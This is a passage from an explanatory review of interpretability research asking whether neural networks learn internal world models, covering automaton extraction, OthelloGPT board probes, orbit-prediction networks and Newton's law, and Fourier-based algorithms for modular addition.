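The third step is the hard one, because nobody can compare the network and the L* automaton on infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues approximate the comparison with a second, rougher automaton, which they make by dividing the space of state vectors into regions, starting with just one, and treating each region as one state. A program explores both automata side by side until it finds a sequence they classify differently, then runs that sequence through the network. If the network's answer differs from the L* automaton's, the program has found a counterexample. If it differs from the rough automaton's, the program splits a region and starts again. The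 process ends when the two automata agree, which still doesn't prove that either one matches the network.

The method recovered the target automaton from networks trained on seven small standard languages, in under two seconds each. It also finds errors. One network was trained to recognize simple email addresses and correctly classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

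Another network had learned to recognize balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, and each automaton that L* proposed was correct only up to some depth. Nearly every counterexample raised this depth by one, until the method found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted.

Extraction works badly on networks with complicated behaviour. When time ran out for the email network, extraction had produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. The counterexamples were still valid, because anyone can run each sequence through the network and compare the output with the known rule.

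### Shortcuts that skip the steps

A transformer has no state vector to carry from step to step. It has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the sequence has symbols, so it cannot use one layer per symbol to update a state. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) ask how a transformer can still follow an automaton. They define a *shortcut* as a way of reproducing the automaton's states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the sequence length.

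"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that there are always shortcuts, ways to compute the state in fewer layers than there are steps. In the parity example, 0 means "keep" and 1 means "switch". Two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one, since two switches amount to a keep. Eight instructions become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. In general, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. For parity, a single layer is enough, because attention can add up all the ones at once and the rest of the layer can work out whether the sum is odd.

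Transformers also find shortcuts in training. Liu and colleagues trained them on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99 percent on new sequences of the same kind. But on parity, accuracy dropped when the share of ones was different from the share in training, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

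Counting the ones would explain these failures. A network that counts stores different numbers for the sequences 1 and 111, although both put the automaton in the same state, and the network must separately learn which counts are odd. When ones and zeros are equally likely, only about one in a thousand 100-symbol sequences contains more than 65 ones, so training includes few examples of high counts. Accuracy did fall on sequences with unusual counts, as one would expect if the network were counting, but Liu and colleagues did not fully trace the mechanism inside the network.

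An exact shortcut gives the right answer for every sequence of the length it is built for, but a network may learn a shortcut that works only for the intermediate values that were common in training. Liu and colleagues got transformers to handle new counts and lengths perfectly by training them to output each state in turn, with a bias towards recent symbols.

### Othello: from a readable board to a usable one

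Researchers have looked for an internal state most thoroughly in networks trained on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

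In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network saw each move as one of 60 symbols and was not given the rules or the board. In new games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. They also trained a network after removing the quarter of games that began on one of the four possible opening squares. When tested on games with all four openings, this network had an error rate of 0.02 percent, so it had not simply memorized sequences.

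They then trained probes to read the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the network's best layer, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

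Like any probing result, this one shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. For example, half of a layer's activations could encode the board perfectly while all later layers use only the other half.

Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board that differed in one square, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected its predictions. For boards that no legal game can produce, the corresponding figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is especially strong evidence because the network cannot have memorized the legal moves for a position that never occurs. The probe had also learned nothing about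 legal moves, only about the contents of squares.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents the Othello board linearly, less than a year after earlier work had concluded that it did not. Linear probes trained to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") were 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes trained to read black or white. Because the same rule of capture applies to both players, storing the board this way lets the network use one set of calculations to predict either player's moves. The probes for colour did worse because recovering a disc's colour requires combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

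The new description also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, and the average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The first linear probes had failed because of what they were trained to predict. Even a researcher who knows the reference system perfectly may describe its state differently from how the network represents it.

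### What the network does with the board

The network seems to predict legal moves using both its internal representation of the board and some quicker route. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. But changing the represented board still changed its predictions in late positions. They also found that the network cannot update the board one move at a time, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. A quicker route could be to predict the empty squares, for instance, since most of them are legal when the board is nearly full.

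Later work found many local rules inside the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the earlier discovery of a unit that responds when someone has just played A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. The unit then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, but the move on A4 may have captured discs in another direction and left the row unchanged, in which case other units have to correct the mistake.

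Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each unit, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the unit's activation from at most four yes/no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. They then switched off the units that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a square legal. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The rules therefore affect the network's output and are fairly specific to their patterns, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also has other mechanisms.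 Some known mechanisms, which carry changes of ownership from move to move, do not take the form of rules.

The network has the right state but computes it in a very untidy way, though this hardly affects its behaviour. When Vafa and colleagues applied their two tests to this network, which was trained on random games, it scored 98 percent on compression, with 99 percent precision and 100 percent recall on distinction. A network of the same design trained on championship games scored 0, 65 and 27 percent on the same measures. When they tested detours by replacing 10 percent of a network's choices with random legal moves, only 5 percent of the championship network's games stayed legal to the end, compared with 97 percent for the network trained on random games.

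The amount of data, rather than the difference between expert and random play, may explain much of the gap between the two networks. The championship network had roughly 112,000 games to learn from, while the network trained on random games had 20 million. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 200,000 random games, and it still chose an illegal move 13.6 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent when trained on the full set of random games.

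Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, and all seven reached error rates below 0.1 percent on random games. When they asked the models for two moves at a time, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. This is odd because a model that nearly always finds a legal move should also find one after reading its own previous move. The way the test asks for both moves may partly explain the increase.

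They also found that a linear mapping could closely align the internal representations of different models. They take this as stronger evidence than probes can give that the models share a representation of the board. But they compared the final hidden layers, just before the output, where models could be similar simply because they have learned to predict the same moves.

### When does a readable state count as a world model?

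People often call an internal board like this a *world model*, but they use the term in different ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a formal definition. Let w be the real situation, such as a game with its board, and let α(w) be what the network receives, such as the list of moves. Cut the network in two at some layer, so that f₁ turns the input into activations and f₂ turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, for which

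g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

in every situation w. In Othello, φ looks at the real board and notes what is on each square, while g is the probe. The equation requires both to give the same answer, at least approximately. Since a trivial case can easily satisfy it, the definition comes with further conditions:

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the model directly from the input |
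| Emergent | No equally simple function can read the model from the output |
| Causal | The model determines some varying aspect of the output |
| Causally complete | The model determines the whole output |
| Local | The conditions hold only in some situations |

This definition concerns a network's internals, whereas Vafa and colleagues define recovery by behaviour alone. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of move sequences would pass Vafa and colleagues' tests, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say that it has a model of the game. Their definition covers only the current state, so a network can satisfy it without being able to simulate the effect of a move.

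The Othello network meets the basic equation well, with a linear g that is right for 99.6 percent of squares. It meets the "learned" condition only in part, because a square is occupied if its symbol occurs in the list of moves, and a linear function of the input can read that. The network did have to work out who owns each disc. Probes on untrained networks do poorly, which supports this, but at least one of these baselines is weak. The linear probe that Nanda and colleagues trained on an untrained network scored at most 37 percent, well below the 62 percent they got by always guessing the most common content of each square.

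The network's representation of the board also appears to be emergent. Many different boards allow the same legal moves, so one could not work out the board even from a perfect list of legal moves. The interventions are good evidence that this representation affects the network's output.

Causal completeness is more doubtful. The legal moves follow from the board, but the late-game results suggest that the network sometimes finds them in another way. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game, so the world model may be partly local. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat Othello as a case where a world model exists alongside brittle heuristics and explains only part of the network's behaviour.

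None of this explains why a network trained only to predict moves should represent the board at all. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a theoretical answer for networks biased toward simple solutions. It measures the complexity of a function on yes/no variables by its degree, the largest number of inputs multiplied together in a single term. The paper proves that, for a single task, computing the hidden state first never lowers the total complexity compared with going straight from input to answer. With many tasks, the network can compute the state once and reuse it, which lowers the total complexity if enough of the tasks become simpler.

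Othello seems to fit this pattern, since judging whether a move to each of 60 squares is legal amounts to 60 tasks that share one board. But the theorem assumes that the hidden state and the input determine each other, and in Othello many lists of moves lead to the same board. The theorem therefore suggests an explanation but doesn't prove that it applies to Othello.

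## Does a network that predicts planetary orbits learn Newton's law?

An Othello board has 64 squares, so researchers can check a network's record of it square by square, but the state of a system described by a law of physics varies continuously. Planetary motion is an especially useful reference system of this kind because it has two quite different descriptions. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between planet and sun, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to many problems that don't involve ellipses. A network that predicts orbits well might be using Kepler's description, Newton's or neither.

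Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on simulated solar systems. Each of their 10 million training sequences lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, either weekly or every six months. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, using 20 billion tokens (the items that make up the sequences).

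On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Going by the published errors, a program that always repeats the last position would account for about 99.8 percent of the variation around each orbit's average. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this program's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

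### Five laws of gravity from one network

To test whether the network used Newton's description, Vafa and colleagues *fine-tuned* it, that is, they continued its training on a small amount of data for a new task, predicting the force on a planet. In Newton's description, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses, and the force is a simple function of these. A network that already uses this state should need few examples to learn the force.

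The researchers first used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points, scaled so that the largest force in each orbit was 1. The network predicted the forces at the other points poorly. For comparison, the researchers built an *oracle*, a simple program that receives the true state and looks up the two most similar labelled points. It predicted the forces well, so there were enough labels for a learner that had the right state.

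In a larger experiment, the network learned to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. The researchers then applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions. This is a computer search through possible formulas for one that is both short and accurate. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each, with these results (constant factors omitted):

| Predictions | Formula found for the force |
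|---|---|
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. More likely, no short formula describes this function well, so the search returns whatever happens to fit the sample. Three of the formulas leave out distance. The second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet, because the planet's mass, m₁, is at most a thousandth of the sun's. Still, if the network had applied Newton's law, the search could have recovered the law from its predictions, as it did for the oracle.

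The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the network could not work out the mass from the positions because it has almost no effect on the orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which fixes the masses' contribution for that orbit and leaves only the effect of distance to predict. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other, and the search returned m₁/exp(r). The masses can't explain the poor results for our own solar system either, since scaling the forces had removed their effect.

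Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly in a small test. Each received an orbit with ten force values and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of the state. Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a network relies on the state when it learns something new. They call it an *inductive bias probe*, after the term for the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when the data leave several possible. Unlike the probes described earlier, it does not read activations. For a reference system with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

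1. Give every state one of two labels at random, and make a small dataset of inputs labelled by their state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat this with many random labellings. The researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The comparison does not count right answers, because a dataset may say nothing about some states. It checks whether inputs in the same state get the same prediction and whether inputs in different states get different ones. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the network's prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two measures are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs:

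R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions.

The parity automaton gives a small example. The sequences 1 and 111 lead to its odd state, while 0 and 11 lead to its even state. Suppose that a network wrongly treats 111 as even. With the labels red and blue, there are four possible labellings:

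| Label for odd / even | Prediction for 1 | Prediction for 111 | Prediction for 0 | Prediction for 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red / blue | red | blue | blue | blue |
| blue / red | blue | red | red | red |
| red / red | red | red | red | red |
| blue / blue | blue | blue | blue | blue |

The predictions for 1 and 111 agree in two rows, and those for 0 and 11 agree in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. The four pairs of inputs in different states give 16 comparisons over the four rows, and the predictions differ in four of these, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that tracked parity perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because two states receive the same label half the time. The researchers therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On such a scale, the example network scores 0.5 on each.

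Neither measure is useful alone, because a network that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

For orbits, the researchers used a continuous version, with labels that were weighted sums of the numbers that make up the state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

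### Networks that merge states with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a simpler system they call a lattice, in which a walker on a short line of positions steps left, steps right or stays put. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. Besides a transformer, these were two recurrent networks (a simple RNN and an LSTM) and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2, that also carry a running summary from step to step. Their preferred next move was always legal on the lattice and legal more than 99 percent of the time in Othello. The table gives their rescaled scores, with the lattice at five positions:

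| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| *Transformer without training on moves* | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores on the lattice were high when the line had two positions and fell as it grew longer. In Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict moves did no better on this test than one that started from random weights.

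This is surprising, since interventions have shown that transformers trained on Othello represent the board and use that representation. The random labels may be part of the reason. Two boards that differ in one square get unrelated labels, but a network that stores each square separately will tend to make similar predictions for them, and D-IB counts this as a fault. The transformer did much better on a more natural task, judging which colour has more discs. Training on moves raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on three tasks of this kind, although this correlation is based on only five architectures.

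The researchers then examined which states the networks confused. On a lattice with five positions, the middle three allow the same moves, and many different Othello boards also share the same legal moves. The researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer in Othello, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. It was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in all five networks, on both the lattice and Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the Othello board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

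Training a network only to predict the next move does little to make it separate such states, except where the difference matters later in the game. But boards with the same legal moves are probably also similar in other ways, and the split does not distinguish the effect of shared legal moves from the effect of those other similarities. Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a similar grouping inside the taxi network trained on random walks, along with an accurate map of streets and intersections that was not apparent from the network's behaviour.

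### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) responded to the orbit network's failure in *From Kepler to Newton*. They argue that transformers can learn Newton's description if the training set-up suits it, and they begin with the 7,000 bins. The network stores each bin as a list of numbers, its embedding, which is random at the start, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those of distant bins until training brings them together. In the network that Vafa's group released, a linear probe recovered a coordinate from its bin's embedding with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

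In Liu and colleagues' experiments with simple waves, more data and fewer bins both improved this spatial map. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality, according to the formula they fitted. They call a poor map a deal breaker, because a network can't compute the force without the distance. That seems too strong, because the original network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have had precise information about location in some form. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the map could be nonlinear.

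Liu and colleagues then gave the network coordinates as plain numbers, so it did not need to learn a map. Vafa's group had tried this and found that bins worked better. One reason is that small errors build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the best noise level, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

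Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use, and trained linear probes to read either the shape of the ellipse or the force:

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They call the network with the long memory Keplerian and the one with the short memory Newtonian. Networks with intermediate memory lengths gave intermediate results. The Keplerian network also predicted better, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise.

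### Why two positions are enough

Newton's law is *second-order*, meaning that it determines the acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes. To continue an orbit, one needs the current position and velocity, and two recent positions supply both. Call the current position r₀, the previous one r₋₁ and the next one r₁, and let Δt be the time between them. The planet has just moved by r₀ − r₋₁. Without a force, it would move by the same amount again. The acceleration a changes this movement by about a × Δt², so

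r₁ ≈ r₀ + (r₀ − r₋₁) + a × Δt²

In a circular orbit of radius 1, with Δt = 0.2 and units where the acceleration at that distance is also 1, a planet's previous position might be (0.9801, −0.1987) and its current one (1, 0). Repeating the last movement would take the planet to (1.0199, 0.1987). The pull towards the sun subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

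The calculation requires the strength of the sun's pull, which depends on the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues used one planet and the same sun in every orbit, so the network could learn this strength once. In the original data, the star's mass ranged from half to five times that of our sun. Calculating that mass from the planet's positions would take two positions and a third measured precisely enough.

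Rounding makes a short memory even less useful for the original data. Over one week, the sun's pull shifts the Earth from a straight path by about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). For Jupiter, the shift is 27 times smaller. A network that receives weekly rounded positions has to combine many of them to detect the pull at all, so it is not surprising that the original network did not learn a calculation that uses only the last few.

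### How much of Newton's law did the designers supply?

Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew the law was second-order. They also placed the sun at the origin, kept its mass fixed and probed the network for force. But nothing in the set-up specifies that the force follows the inverse square of the distance. The two-position limit would also suit a weight on a spring, so the network still had to learn how this particular force varies.

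The probe result is weaker evidence than an R² of 0.999 suggests. If the time steps are short, the equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, (r₁ − 2r₀ + r₋₁)/Δt². So a network that receives the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one has nearly everything a linear probe needs to read the force. Intervening on the represented force would be more convincing, but Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes. Their suggestion that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations is speculation.

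### Does fine-tuning reveal what a network has learned?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. Fine-tuning had also made information about speed and distance harder to read from the network's deeper layers.

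They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system but not the experiment that produced the five formulas, where Vafa's group reports drawing star masses from the full range.

The fine-tuning test can also give false positives. On a simulated supernova, the original network predicted badly and the linear probe found almost nothing. Internò and colleagues still cut the error from 140 to 18 percent by fine-tuning the whole network, because it learned the quantity during the test.

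Their own result does not establish that the orbit network was Newtonian. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, and the ellipse-fitting network of Liu and colleagues reached about 0.9 for force. The best formula they extracted contains a 1/r² term, but it also has an extra sine term and does not include the masses as Newton's law does.

Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning shows what the network uses when it learns a new task. Vafa's group care about this because people often adapt large pretrained networks to new tasks. If adaptation destroys useful information, that limits the network for these users, but it is not evidence that the information was never there.

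The fine-tuning test seems to pick up some differences in what networks learned beforehand. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several versions of a similar transformer on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored each predicted force direction by the cosine of its angle to the true direction, which is 1 when the two match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain version averaged 0.34. A version that had learned positions relative to the star and also trained on how its activations should change over time averaged 0.54. The fine-tuning procedure was the same, so the difference came from the earlier training, although they trained each version only once for this comparison.

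### Is an ellipse the wrong answer?

Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that a Keplerian network has a valid world model. People can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and several theories may fit equally well when the only task is to predict orbits. He suggests that more varied tasks would favour Newton's laws, because fitting ellipses does not work for chaotic motion.

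The way Vafa's group made their data supports him. They left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's description is therefore exact for every orbit in the training data, so fitting ellipses predicts those orbits without error, and no amount of such data would include a case where it fails.

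The network's predictions do not show that it can also supply forces. Even good forecasts can be physically inconsistent. When Christou and colleagues helped a transformer to use the relative motion of the bodies, its average squared error in position fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but the angular momentum of its orbits, which should stay constant, varied more.

Newton's law and a description of orbits as exact ellipses would give different predictions for two heavy planets that pull on each other, because the law still holds but the paths are no longer exact ellipses. None of the orbit networks described here trained on such systems.

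## What algorithm does a network learn for clock arithmetic?

Unlike predicting planetary motion, some tasks have several correct methods that always give the same answers, so only looking inside the network can show which one it uses. The task researchers have studied most closely in this way is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of clocks. Seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock, because 9 + 7 = 16 and the clock starts again after 12. In general, modular addition means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, the *modulus*.

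Modular addition is useful for checking what a network has learned because the function is exact and its full table is small. With a modulus of 113, there are 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can test the network on every pair. Small networks can learn to get them all right. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7, so anything it learns about the order of the numbers must come from the sums.

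The task became popular because of *grokking*, a delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that networks trained on small tables of this kind could go from chance to perfect accuracy on the missing entries long after they had fitted the training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reproduced the effect with a one-layer transformer and a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the pairs, and it soon got these right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent. They then worked out how the trained network computes its answers.

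### Adding angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. With a modulus of 12, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 480 degrees, which is a full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 4.

The network stores each point as two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. It can get the cosine and sine of the combined angle by multiplying these:

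cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 7, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 120 degrees.

The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between the combined position and the candidate's position. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as high. In the example, 3 and 5 are only 30 degrees from 4 and score 0.87. With a modulus of 113, the gap between the right answer and its neighbours shrinks to 0.0015. Larger weights could magnify this gap, but training included *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so discourages large weights.

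Using several circles solves the problem. At frequency k, each number sits k times as far round as it does on the ordinary clock. At frequency 5, neighbouring hours are 150 degrees apart, so 3 and 5 lie nearly opposite 4. These are the scores for 9 + 7 at three frequencies:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
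| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 8 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 9 or 11 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

On each circle, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one, but these differ from circle to circle, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Switching to a different single frequency would not widen the gap between the right answer and the nearest wrong one. Because 113 is prime, every circle has the same 113 evenly spaced points in a different order.

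### The evidence in the weights

A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the network's embedding of the inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any notable extent, whereas random weights would contain some of all 56. The later parts of the network made significant use of five.

The same five frequencies also appear in the weights that turn the hidden units' activations into scores. These weights consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine at each frequency. The cosine or sine of the combined angle accounts for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in activity along each pattern. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores (113 candidates for each of the 12,769 pairs).

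Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70 percent. When the researchers instead removed the ten patterns from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

These results show that the network depends on a few frequencies and on the combined angle. They are weaker evidence about how it combines the two angles, and most later disputes are about that step.

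### Watching the method form

Nanda and colleagues also used their explanation to follow the network through training. They calculated a *restricted loss*, which keeps only the five final frequencies in the scores, and an *excluded loss*, which removes those frequencies and covers only the training examples. Restricted loss falls as the Fourier method begins to work, and excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

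For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss then dropped suddenly, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution. The jump in accuracy therefore came after the method had largely formed. Excluded and restricted loss could not have forecast the jump, though, because calculating them requires knowing the final frequencies.

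Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found parts of the method even in networks that never learned to get unseen sums right. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer on sums modulo 97 and made up to 30 percent of the training answers wrong. At 30 percent, the networks got 0.4 percent of unseen sums right. Swaroop then replaced each unit's weights with perfect waves that kept the unit's main frequency and phases (the positions of its waves), and average accuracy rose to 95.8 percent.

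This replacement supplies much of the solution, because the noisy networks lacked perfect waves. But perfect waves give right answers only if each unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and Swaroop's procedure takes the phases from the network. The most regular units had learned this relation even though the networks gave wrong answers.

### Averaging the points instead

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on sums modulo 59 and found a second method, which combines two points without multiplying their coordinates. They call this method the *pizza* and the method of adding angles the *clock*.

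The pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, 9 and 7 add to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 240 degrees. The numbers 1 and 3 also add to 4, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 60 degrees. Every other pair that adds to 4 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each answer has a different line. The network can identify the line by doubling the direction. Doubling either 240 or 60 degrees gives the direction of 120 degrees, which is the position of 4.

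A network can double a direction using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t. Two ordinary units together can compute an absolute value. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that trained networks use a more accurate version with many units. Each unit contributes something like a narrow strip under a curve, and the strips together approximate an area proportional to the required cosine. They confirmed this interpretation on another 150 transformers.

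The method has a weak spot. On the ordinary clock face, 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is also the centre, although the two pairs have different sums. More generally, the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two points move apart, and the scores shrink with it:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

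Here a and b are the inputs, c is the candidate answer, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers at the given frequency. Additional circles can again make up for the weakness. For example, 5 and 11 fall on the same point at frequency 2.

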